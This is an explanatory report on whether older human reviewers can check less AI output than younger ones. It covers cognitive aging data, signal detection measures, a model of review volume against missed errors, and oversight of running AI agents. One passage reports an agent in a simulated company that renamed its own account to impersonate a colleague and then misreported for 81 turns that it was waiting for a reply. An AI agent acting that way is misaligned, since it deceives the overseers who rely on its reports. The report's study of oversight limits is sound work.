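# Cognitive aging and how much AI output a human reviewer can check

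## The argument from cognitive aging to review limits, and the terms it uses

A hospital radiologist works through a queue of head scans. An AI system has already marked the regions of each scan likely to show bleeding and drafted a report. The radiologist compares the draft with the images, then signs, corrects or rejects it. Most drafts are right, but if the radiologist signs a wrong one, the treating doctor receives it as a finding.

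Specialists call this kind of work human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses human oversight in medical diagnosis, hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery.

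The volume of AI output makes it hard to review. Someone with a generative AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Like drinking from a firehose* (2026), and the expert who receives it then spends hours reading and fixing it.

A reviewer is a person who checks AI outputs and can accept, correct or reject them. Review volume is the number of outputs one reviewer receives in a set period. A miss is a wrong output that the reviewer accepts. The workload limit is the highest review volume at which the reviewer still catches errors at the required rate. The question is whether older reviewers have a lower workload limit than younger ones.

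### The argument

There is an obvious reason to think they do:

1. Working memory, processing speed and the ability to divide attention fall with age.
2. Checking AI output depends on these abilities.
3. High review volume overloads them, and does so sooner in older reviewers.
4. What holds for laboratory volunteers holds for trained reviewers.

Conclusion: older reviewers miss more errors at high volume, and need lower workload limits.

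Parts of this argument appear in existing papers. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, attributes the limit on review capacity to limits on attention, working memory and sustained vigilance, which is close to premises 2 and 3. But Naito's model has no term for a reviewer's age, and Naito calls its capacity constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. *When technology meets aging*, a paper on older employees and AI, links declines in attention and memory to a reduced capacity for high-intensity tasks in some people, and adds that the timing and extent of decline vary widely between individuals.

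The argument depends on premise 3 more than it seems to. Lower ability causes misses only when the task demands more than the reviewer has. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the average older reviewer can hold three facts in mind and the average younger one four. If checking a draft requires holding two facts, both can do it. If it requires four, only the older reviewer drops one. If it requires five, both drop facts. So even if we accept premises 1 and 2, the argument predicts a clear age gap only over some range of demand, and it needs evidence that real review volumes fall inside that range.

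Premise 4 is easy to overlook. Most participants in laboratory studies of aging have never done the task before, whereas a radiologist may have read scans for thirty years.

The conclusion combines two claims, that older reviewers miss more errors and that they need lower limits. The first is about averages, so it isn't enough to decide what limit a particular reviewer needs.

### The abilities

Working memory is the small store that holds information in mind during other mental work. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of multiplying 17 by 6 mentally. Most people work out 60, hold it in mind, work out 42, and add the two. Someone who forgets the 60 while working out the 42 has reached the limit of working memory. A standard test is backward digit span, in which a person hears a string of digits and repeats them in reverse order. The radiologist also uses working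 memory to compare a measurement in the second paragraph of a draft with one in the fifth.

Processing speed is how fast a person carries out simple mental operations, such as checking that the card number typed into a web form matches the card. The tests are deliberately easy, so that almost everyone would get every item right with unlimited time. Salthouse (2019), in *Trajectories of Normal Cognitive Aging*, used three such tests. In one of them, pattern comparison, the person decides as fast as possible whether the two simple figures in each pair are the same.

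Divided attention means doing two tasks at the same time, as when a driver follows directions while talking to a passenger. Researchers test it by giving people each task alone and then both together. The dual-task cost is the speed or accuracy people lose when they do both. In a common version of the test, people solve reasoning problems while remembering a string of digits, and each task tends to interfere with the other. Divided attention is therefore hard to separate cleanly from working memory, and a single weakness could show up in tests of both.

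Sustained attention means keeping attention on one task for a long time, as a lifeguard does at a quiet pool. The classic test comes from Norman Mackworth's work on radar operators in the 1940s. For up to two hours, a volunteer watches a pointer step round a blank clock face once a second and reports each time it jumps two steps instead of one, which happens only occasionally. A fall in detection over the session is called a vigilance decrement.

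Premise 1 omits sustained attention, which a reviewer with a full queue clearly needs. It is less clear how closely the clock test resembles reviewing. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight often involves long stretches of passive monitoring, which people are poorly suited to. The radiologist's queue is also tedious, but it requires a decision on every item.

### Fluid abilities and accumulated knowledge

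Psychologists class working memory, processing speed and reasoning about unfamiliar problems as fluid abilities, which people use to take in new information, work on it and act on the result. They distinguish these from crystallized ability, the accumulated knowledge a person can retrieve and apply, which is usually measured with vocabulary tests. Fluid and crystallized abilities follow different courses over adult life, so "cognitive decline" is a poor description of what happens to a working adult between 30 and 65.

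Premise 1 covers only fluid abilities, but a reviewer also uses accumulated knowledge. Someone who knows that doctors never give a certain drug at a certain dose sees the error in a draft at once, without having to work it out or hold anything in mind. Knowledge can also increase how much a person holds in working memory. A scrambled string of letters is easier to repeat if it contains BBC or USA, because the reader stores a familiar group as one item. An experienced radiologist may likewise store a familiar combination of findings as one item, while a novice has to remember each finding separately.

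That could make premise 2 partly false, or make premise 4 fail even if the first three hold, though at this stage this is only a possibility. Knowledge helps a reviewer catch errors that contradict something they know. It helps much less when a report contradicts itself from one page to another and each statement is plausible on its own.

### Comparing people of different ages

A cross-sectional study tests people of different ages at one time. This is quick, but it mixes the effects of aging with differences between generations, which researchers call cohort differences. A 65-year-old and a 25-year-old grew up decades apart, with different schooling and different work. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) weighted their data so that every age group had the same mix of educational levels as people aged 25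 to 34. This adjusts for education but not for other differences between generations.

A longitudinal study tests the same people repeatedly as they age. This removes the cohort problem but introduces others. People tend to do better on a test they have taken before, which can hide a real decline. If those who are struggling drop out first, the remaining participants look better preserved than the original group was. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) corrects for a further distortion. A person with an unusually low first score probably had some bad luck that day, so their second score will tend to be higher even if their ability has not changed. Unusually high scorers tend to score lower the second time because they probably had some good luck.

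A compromise design, which Salthouse calls quasi-longitudinal, compares people from the same cohort at different ages but tests each person only once. For a group of people born in 1960, researchers might test half in 2010, at age 50, and the other half in 2020, at age 60.

The relevant study design depends on the question. Whether a hospital's 60-year-old reviewers currently miss more errors than its 30-year-old reviewers is a cross-sectional question, and the patient is affected the same way whether aging or schooling explains the gap. Whether a particular radiologist's review limit will have to come down over the next ten years is a longitudinal question. Practice complicates the research, but it is also an ordinary part of the radiologist's job.

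Both kinds of study commonly report differences as an effect size, d. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If older adults score half a standard deviation below younger adults on average, d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of the older group still score above the younger group's average.

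### Misses, false alarms and two kinds of bad reviewer

False alarms, which are correct outputs flagged as wrong, must be counted along with misses, because a reviewer can avoid every miss by rejecting everything.

Take 1,000 AI outputs, of which 50 are wrong and 950 correct. Two reviewers check all of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught (of 50) | 40 | 40 |
| Misses | 10 | 10 |
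| Correct outputs accepted (of 950) | 931 | 760 |
| False alarms | 19 | 190 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.90 | 1.68 |
| Criterion, c | 0.61 | 0.00 |

The two reviewers have the same miss rate, but they are not equally good. About two in three of the outputs A flags are wrong (40 of 59), compared with about one in six for B (40 of 230), and someone has to deal with B's 190 false alarms.

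The share of correct decisions is no better as a measure, because B gets 80% of them right, while a reviewer who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would get 95% right.

The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose as a framework for studying how people detect errors in AI output. The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more of this evidence on average, but the evidence is noisy, so some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence levels for wrong and correct outputs lie, which determines how well the reviewer can distinguish them. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before flagging an output.

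With H for the proportion of wrong outputs caught and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For reviewer A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.02) is −2.05, which gives a d′ of 2.90. (This d′, read "d-prime", is a different quantity from the effect size d.) A c of zero is neutral. A positive c means that the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before flagging anything, and is in that sense lenient towards the AI system.

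Two more reviewers, C and D, each miss 20 of the 50 wrong outputs, twice as many as A. C raises only 4 false alarms, while D raises 68. C has a d′ of 2.89, practically the same as A's, but a much more lenient criterion of 1.19. D has the same criterion as A, 0.61, but a d′ of only 1.72. C therefore tells wrong outputs from right ones as well as A does but lets more through, while D is worse at telling them apart. The miss rate alone, 40% for both, doesn't show this difference.

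C and D need different remedies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on signal detection theory lists instructions, incentives and the trade-off between speed and accuracy among the things that move a criterion. If C is persuaded to flag more readily, C can match A's 10 misses, but with 15 extra false alarms. If D got down to 10 misses in the same way, D would raise about 181 false alarms in all, the same result as reviewer B. If anything helps D, it will be more time per item, better tools or more training.

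If a study finds that older people miss more errors, their false alarms can help explain why. More misses with fewer false alarms would suggest leniency, which may come from a cautious temperament, a manager who dislikes delays, or automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence against it. A lower workload limit seems poorly suited to addressing any of these causes. If false alarms stayed the same or rose, the extra misses would suggest lower sensitivity, which the argument from aging depends on.

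In a live queue nobody knows which outputs are wrong, so an organisation that wants these figures has to plant enough known mistakes, or seeded errors, among the real items and count how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches every seeded error, H is 1 and z is undefined. With 50 seeded errors, the usual fix is to enter 49.5 out of 50 instead.

The other difficulty is that d′ assumes the evidence is equally spread out for wrong and for correct outputs. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, doubt this for airport screening, since prohibited items vary in how hard they are to spot, which widens the spread on one side. AI errors surely vary as well, from a wrong patient name to a subtly wrong inference. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a second measure alongside d′:

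dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence for harmless items divided by the spread for targets, and they suggest setting it at 0.5. Reviewer A then scores 2.36 and reviewer C 1.99, so C, who appeared as able as A but more lenient in the previous calculation, now also appears somewhat less able.

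## What checking AI output demands and how volume turns into missed errors

Premise 2 is that checking AI output depends on working memory, processing speed and divided attention. It is easiest to judge by following one review from start to finish.

### One review, step by step

A patient writes to ask her doctor whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. An AI system drafts a reply saying she can, with food, for up to a week. But her record lists a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. The doctor has to notice this before sending the reply.

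| Step | What the doctor does | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the criteria | Brings to mind what the reply must do: answer the question, fit this patient, be safe | Working memory, unless a checklist is on the screen |
| Read | Reads the question and the draft | Processing speed |
| Compare with the source | Keeps "ibuprofen" in mind while searching the record | Working memory, and speed if the record is long |
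| Decide | Judges whether the mismatch matters | Accumulated knowledge |
| Record | Signs the draft, or rewrites it | Speed, plus knowledge if the draft needs rewriting |

The right-hand column comes from reasoning about the task, not from measurements.

Comparing the draft with the record is probably the hardest step. The doctor has to hold a detail from the draft in mind and recognise that one line in a long medication list conflicts with it. A longer draft contains more claims, and each may need to be checked separately against the record.

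But the draft stays on the screen, so a doctor who forgets a detail halfway down the list can look back in a few seconds. When reviewers set their own pace, a weak working memory should mostly slow them down. It makes them less accurate when they have no time to look back or don't realise they have forgotten something. A full queue could therefore hurt reviewers with weak working memory more than others.

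Knowledge shortens the search. A doctor who knows about the interaction reads "ibuprofen" and looks straight for blood thinners.

Divided attention barely matters here, because the doctor does one thing at a time, but it matters more if the doctor questions an AI assistant while reading. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, tested this kind of set-up on 20 computer science students, nearly all under 30, who read short Java programs with and without a chatbot. A small motor on the student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. Slower presses suggest that the main task is taking up more mental capacity. Reaction times were 11.2% longer with the chatbot, even after the researchers excluded periods when students were typing, but the students rated their workload about the same. They understood the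 programs almost perfectly either way, so the experiment can't show whether the extra load would cause errors on harder material.

Real reviews are also less orderly than the table. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) studied ten developers who thought aloud during 34 reviews of colleagues' code. The developers first worked out what a change was for. They then repeated a loop of understanding one part, assessing it and deciding what to do next, until they reached a verdict on the whole change. The context they needed was often in other tools, such as issue trackers and test reports, and a reviewer has to remember information while moving between them.

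Heander and colleagues compare this process to how experienced fire commanders make decisions. A commander recognises a situation as typical and takes the first action that seems likely to work, without listing the alternatives. If reviewers do the same, experience can replace much of their step-by-step reasoning, but they may also treat an output as routine because it looks familiar and miss an unusual error in it.

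### How much working memory matters

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* tests premise 2 fairly directly for working memory. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 software developers, most of them professionals, to review one small and two large code changes containing planted errors, with no time limit. Forty-five of them also took a working memory test, in which they remembered letters while doing simple arithmetic.

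Developers' working memory scores had almost no relationship with the total number of errors they found. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. It was 0.24 for errors that can be found only, or much more easily, by combining information from different parts of the code, and −0.01 for all other errors. The time a developer spent was a better predictor of total errors found, with a correlation of 0.35.

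These results probably understate the role of working memory across the whole population. Half the developers scored 45 or more out of 50 on the memory test, so the test could do little to distinguish among the best. Of the 92 people who submitted the first review, 42 didn't finish all three, and those who stayed may have found the work easier.

Still, the pattern fits the task analysis. To catch the ibuprofen error, the doctor has to compare the draft with the medication list, since each looks fine alone, whereas an impossible dose is visible in the draft itself. So premise 2 is more convincing for some errors than for others, and how much a reviewer's working memory matters will depend on which kind the AI system tends to make.

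### Supervising agents that are still running

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Supervising one is different from checking a finished draft. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that software developers start overseeing their agents while configuring them and planning the work, and keep checking what the agents do as they run.

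Suppose a developer has five agents running, each working on a different part of a program and stopping now and then to ask for permission. While the developer reads one agent's request, the other four carry on. The developer has to remember each agent's task and existing permissions, and recall where the work stood at every switch. The agents also set much of the pace. Divided attention is therefore one of the main demands, though it hardly mattered for the doctor's single reply.

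The developer can go back to the logs, but that may take much longer than glancing back at a draft. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that when several agents work together, the planning behind a decision is spread over many exchanges between them. No single log then contains the full chain of reasoning.

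Errors can also stay hidden for a long time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the original mistake. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed. The tracing is uncertain, since the AI model rated its confidence as high for only 38 of its records.

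In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. A supervisor who checked during that time would have seen an agent waiting for a reply, which is normal. To find the error, the supervisor would have had to go back to the message or the account name.

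*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they read the usual step-by-step log. The one new display it tested set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The extra confidence isn't useful without better accuracy, but faster checking still helps someone with a long queue.

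### When there are too many outputs for the time

For both kinds of work, the effect of a given volume depends on how long each review takes and how much time the reviewer has, so neither becomes impossible at a fixed volume.

Naito puts this in a simple model. Let V be the number of outputs in a period, L the minutes that one full review takes and C the minutes available. Full review of everything is possible only if

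V × L ≤ C

If p is the share of outputs that contain an error and d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, the number of errors left undetected is

V × p × (1 − d)

A reviewer who receives 200 outputs a day and needs 3 minutes for each would need 600 minutes to review them all in full. If the reviewer has only 360 minutes, they could give 120 outputs the full 3 minutes and pass the other 80 unread, or spend 1.8 minutes on each of the 200. With an error rate of 5%, 10 of the 200 outputs would be wrong.

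Which is better depends on how detection grows with time. Studies of visual inspection, such as looking for flaws in a sheet of metal, often use a random-search model. The inspector's eye lands here and there with no memory of where it has already been, and every glance has the same small chance of hitting the flaw. The chance of having found it after t minutes is then

d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/T)

where T sets how slow the search is. To illustrate, suppose that a full review catches 80% of errors, so that d(3) = 0.8. That makes T about 1.86 minutes. These numbers are invented for the example.

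If the reviewer reads 120 outputs in full, those outputs contain 6 errors on average, and the reviewer misses 1.2 of them. The 80 unread outputs contain another 4, so 5.2 errors get through. If the reviewer instead spends 1.8 minutes on each of the 200 outputs, d is 0.62, meaning the reviewer catches 62% of errors, and only 3.8 of the 10 get through. Spreading the time catches more errors because the first minute spent on an output finds 42% of errors, while the third adds only 14 percentage points.

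That assumes a reviewer can start finding errors immediately. For a long document this is unrealistic, because the reviewer has to read a certain amount before being able to tell whether anything is wrong. If reading takes a fixed time r before the search begins, the formula becomes d(t) = 1 − exp(−(t − r)/T) for any t greater than r. Keeping a full 3-minute review at 80% detection gives these results:

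| Fixed reading time per output | Errors missed: 120 outputs at 3 minutes | Errors missed: 200 outputs at 1.8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 minute | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 minutes | 5.2 | 7.2 |

The two plans break even at a reading time of just under a minute. Above that, reviewing fewer outputs properly is better. At exactly one minute, though, the best choice is between the two plans, with about 2.3 minutes spent on each of 156 outputs, which leaves 4.9 errors.

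The assumption of random search also matters. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) investigates when the exponential curve typically assumed in research on search is valid. A careful reviewer might instead go through an output line by line and never reread. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* calculates the speed that best balances the cost of time against the cost of errors for inspectors who search this way. In the simplest version of systematic search, detection rises in a straight line with time, so the two plans tie at 5.2 missed errors even with no fixed reading time.

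These figures assume that the reviewer picks the 120 outputs at random. Full review of a selection looks much better if the reviewer can tell in advance which outputs are risky. If the 120 included 8 of the 10 errors, only 3.6 errors would get through, fewer than the 3.8 from spreading time evenly under random search.

Time spent on corrections makes the shortage worse. If each correction takes five minutes, fixing the 4.8 errors the reviewer catches in 120 outputs takes 24 minutes, enough for eight more reviews. Doctors may spend longer editing an AI draft than writing a reply themselves, according to an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, reported in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Clinicians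 in real-world pilots needed to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts had reduced their burden.

In the model, a reviewer's workload limit depends on what share of errors they must catch. With no fixed reading time, a reviewer can check 120 outputs a day if they must catch 80% of errors, 83 if they must catch 90%, and 210 if they must catch 60%. A reviewer who takes 20% longer to reach the 80% detection rate can check 100 a day instead of 120.

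An organisation that exceeds the limit may not notice. Suppose the reviewer always divides the 360 minutes equally among the outputs. With 120 outputs, they catch 4.8 errors and miss 1.2. With 400, they have 54 seconds for each, catch 7.7 errors and miss 12.3. A manager who counts only corrections would conclude that the reviewer is doing more good than before. Naito makes the general point that institutions see the errors reviewers catch and respond to those.

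Adding reviewers raises C, but growth in volume can quickly use up the gain. Naito calculates that if total load grows by 30% a year, doubling the available review time delays overload by 2.6 years. That calculation applies to places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the number of patients limits the volume.

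### Oversight saturation

In the model, reviewers run out of time but use each minute equally well. Real reviewers may also stop trying as hard. Reid and colleagues call it oversight saturation when agents act faster and on a larger scale than people can keep up with, and scrutiny weakens as a result.

They describe several ways this happens. Automation bias leads reviewers to trust the output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. Some disengage altogether, and over time they may lose the skills needed to check the work. These problems may not be visible at first, because the reviewer still clears the queue and every output still has a person's approval.

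Rushing lowers sensitivity because the reviewer collects less evidence about each output. Reflexive approval, however, looks more like a very lenient criterion. More time per output should therefore help a rushed reviewer, but it might not help a disengaged one, who isn't using the time available.

Reid and colleagues recommend using seeded errors to test reviewers under their normal load. For cases from past work, where nobody knows the right answer, reviewers can establish it by examining the same material with enough time and resources. The difference between their results under normal load and their results with enough time is an estimate of how much the load reduces accuracy. They also suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

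### How often reviewers miss errors

Experiments on people checking AI output have found high miss rates even when there was little to check.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people aged 19 to 35 to complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent error that passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

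Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had usable results, or 39%. The other 43 show where reviewing went wrong:

- In 6 cases the participant relied on the automatic check alone.
- In 23, the participant did some further checking, but only of a general kind, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the actual one.
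- In 5, the participant produced evidence of the error and didn't recognise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the error but failed to fix it.

The most common problem was that people didn't work out what could be wrong with the particular piece of code. A shortage of working memory or speed alone doesn't easily explain this. Differences in knowledge or effort seem more likely causes. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent errors, compared with 17% for beginners, though those groups had only seven and six people.

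Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the error and testing the result, so the difference is not evidence that participants would have caught the missed errors with another five minutes.

Another result conflicts with any model in which detection depends only on time. When a silent error came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 out of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that alertness can fade after a single good output, and in most real queues nearly every output is good.

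Doctors did no better in a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Each erroneous draft got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

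Eighteen messages is a small load. Primary care physicians typically process about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half each day, or about 36 seconds per message, according to figures cited in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. If physicians miss two thirds of the errors in a queue of 18, lowering the daily volume may not be enough to raise detection to 80%.

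The third source is a 2026 survey of 1,488 workers by the consulting firm BCG. Its error figures are a poor guide to missed errors because the workers reported them themselves, and a reviewer who accepts a wrong output usually thinks it is right. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent errors that went unresolved. Self-reports of mental effort have a similar weakness. The students tested by White and colleagues didn't notice the extra load that showed in their reaction times.

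None of these three sources varied the amount of output people had to check. Everyone in the coding study had six tasks, every physician had 18 messages, and the survey covered only the workloads people already had. The sources show that people miss many AI errors, but not that they miss more when they have more to check.

Evidence that Naito cites on patent examiners comes closer to testing that. When promotions reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. Examiners who only became less strict would also grant weaker patents, so this doesn't separate a loss of sensitivity from a change in criterion. But it does link less time per item to worse decisions by trained professionals in their real jobs.

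The code-review experiment by Baum and colleagues varied the size of each review instead. The researchers compared how often developers found one type of error, two inputs to a function in the wrong order. Developers found it in 76% of the small reviews. When the large change containing this type of error was the first of their two large reviews, they found one such error only 36% of the time. Although the developers had no deadline, they spent an average of 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on their second, and found fewer errors in the second.

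Baum and colleagues couldn't tell whether the larger reviews overloaded the developers or just made them less willing to put in the effort. If overload was the cause, performance should have dropped more between small and large reviews for developers with lower working memory scores, which is close to what premise 3 predicts for older reviewers. The difference they found was far from statistically significant, but with 45 people, many of them near the top of the memory test, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

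## Working memory and processing speed across adult life

The newest edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the WAIS-5, has a separate score for each of these two abilities. Its publisher tested Americans aged 20 to 90 in 2023 and early 2024, and Winter and colleagues compared the results by age. People aged 25 to 34 average about 100 points, and the standard deviation is about 15. These are some of the averages after the adjustment for education:

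| Age | Processing speed | Working memory | Verbal comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 103.5 | 99.3 | 100.9 |
| 30–34 | 100.3 | 99.5 | 101.0 |
| 45–54 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 103.7 |
| 55–64 | 90.9 | 93.2 | 102.9 |
| 65–69 | 88.3 | 95.6 | 103.3 |
| 75–79 | 80.8 | 91.5 | 103.5 |

Premise 1 is true on average of both working memory and processing speed, but speed falls further. People aged 55 to 64 score 0.84 standard deviations below those aged 20 to 24 on speed, and half of that gap is between the 45–54 and 55–64 groups. On working memory, the 55–64 group scores 0.48 standard deviations below the best group, ages 25 to 29. Verbal comprehension, which relies on accumulated knowledge, doesn't fall until people are in their 80s.

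The working memory score is higher at 65–69 than at 55–64, but this is probably chance, since each age group has only about 150 people. Education explains little of the fall in speed. Without the education adjustment, the 55–64 group's speed score would be 89.9 instead of 90.9.

### Working memory depends on the test

The WAIS-5 working memory score is a composite, and age affects some working memory tasks much more than others. Johnson, Logie and Brockmole (2010), in *Working Memory Tasks Differ in Factor Structure Across Age Cohorts*, analysed tests that more than 95,000 people aged 18 to 90 took on the BBC's website. Three of the tests show how different the results can be:

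- **Visual patterns.** People saw a grid of blue and white squares for two seconds and then marked where the blue ones had been. Scores were highest at ages 18 to 20 and lower in every older group. The average fell from 5.5 patterns to 3.7 by ages 56 to 60.
- **Digit span.** People saw a string of digits and typed it back. Scores rose until the early 30s and then fell slowly. At 56 to 60 people still did slightly better than those aged 18 to 20, and the clear drop came only after 65.
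- **Sentence span.** People judged whether simple sentences were true while remembering the last word of each. The average fell from 27.5 words at ages 18 to 20 to 23.6 at 56 to 60, and to 19.7 at 66 to 70.

Sentence span is the closest of the three measures to reviewing, because people have to remember one thing while judging another. It starts to decline earlier than digit span, but declines much more gradually than memory for visual patterns. If these differences carry over to real work, age should affect someone comparing scans more than someone checking text.

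About three quarters of the variation in scores on each test was unrelated to the other tests, so a reviewer's score on one working memory test only weakly predicts their score on another.

The participants were volunteers, and only about 1,700 of them were over 65. Johnson and colleagues think the older volunteers were probably more unusual for their age than the younger ones, since they had chosen to take a computerised memory test. If so, the real differences between age groups are larger than those measured.

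Laboratory studies often use a different task, the n-back. People see a series of items one at a time and say whether each matches the one n places earlier. In the 1-back version they compare each item with the one just before it. In the 2-back version they have to set an item aside, deal with the next one, and then return to the first.

Verhaeghen, Geigerman and colleagues, in *Resolving Age-Related Differences in Working Memory*, report the results of a 2018 meta-analysis by Bopp and Verhaeghen. Older adults were less accurate than younger adults on both the 1-back task (d = 0.50, 36 studies) and the 2-back task (d = 0.97, 49 studies). The gap was about twice as large on the 2-back task, which requires people to leave an item and come back to it, as a reviewer does when searching a record for something that contradicts a draft.

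The loss may not be one of memory. Verhaeghen and colleagues tested 29 younger and 28 older adults on an n-back task with slanted lines. In the 1-back version, older adults noticed a change in angle 75% of the time when it was about 14 degrees, compared with 8 degrees for younger adults. When the researchers adjusted the lines so that everyone found the 1-back task equally hard, the age gap in the 2-back task disappeared.

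In this task, older adults seem to have taken in the lines less precisely than younger adults did, but to have remembered what they took in about as well. The experiment can't show whether poorer eyesight or poorer attention caused this. A clearer display might help a reviewer with poorer eyesight but probably wouldn't help with poorer attention. The study was also small, and letters and words are much easier to see precisely than the tilt of a line.

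Different abilities also peak at different ages. *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (Hartshorne and Germine, 2015) combined online tests of 48,537 people with existing data from standard IQ and memory tests. Processing speed peaked at about 18 or 19, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Skills Peak at Different Ages Across Adulthood*. Working memory peaked in the late 20s to early 30s and then declined slowly, while vocabulary kept improving until 65 to 70, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Smarter by the minute, sort of* (2015). By these figures, a 35-year-old reviewer is already past the peak in processing speed and working memory, the two abilities premise 1 covers here, yet nobody proposes a lower workload limit for 35-year-olds. The effect of the decline on reviewing depends on how large it is and whether the work is demanding enough for it to show.

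### How slowness could cause errors

Salthouse (1996), in *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition*, argues that much of the age-related decline in memory and reasoning comes from a decline in processing speed. He proposes two mechanisms to explain why slower people would make more mistakes as well as take longer.

The limited-time mechanism applies when there is a deadline. Early steps use up the time, so later ones are rushed or never happen. Suppose a reviewer has three minutes to read a report and check it against the source. If reading takes two minutes, one minute is left for checking. If reading takes two and a half minutes, only half a minute is left, so a 25 percent increase in reading time halves the time for checking.

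The simultaneity mechanism can operate without a deadline, because people lose information from working memory as time passes or as new information displaces it. Suppose the reviewer remembers a total from page two and is adding up the figures on page five to see if they match. If the addition takes too long, the reviewer may forget the total from page two before finishing. Salthouse argues that slow processing reduces how much information is available at once, even if older people forget no faster than younger people. Studies of forgetting have found similar rates across adult life.

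Giving a reviewer more time per output directly addresses the limited-time mechanism. It addresses the simultaneity mechanism only indirectly, because a reviewer who notices that they have forgotten the total can look at page two again. Salthouse likewise expects such losses to lead either to errors or to time-consuming repetition of steps.

The main evidence for the theory is statistical. When researchers compare older and younger people with the same processing speed, the age differences in working memory become much smaller. We would expect this if slowness caused the memory loss, but also if something else, such as deterioration in the brain's wiring, caused both. The slanted-line experiment suggests another possibility, that some of the loss begins in perception or attention.

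Salthouse doesn't claim that speed explains everything, and says that experience can partly get around limits on processing. People may also adapt as they slow down, for instance by relying on solutions they already know.

### Slower responses without slower thinking

Most tests of processing speed measure how quickly people respond. But someone may respond slowly because they think slowly, because they want to be sure, or because their fingers are slow. Researchers can separate these causes with the diffusion model, which applies to quick choices between two options, such as deciding whether two shapes are the same.

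In the model, a person collects noisy evidence about the right answer, and a running total moves towards one of two boundaries, one for each option. The person responds when the total reaches a boundary. Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020), in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, describe three quantities that researchers estimate from people's response times and errors:

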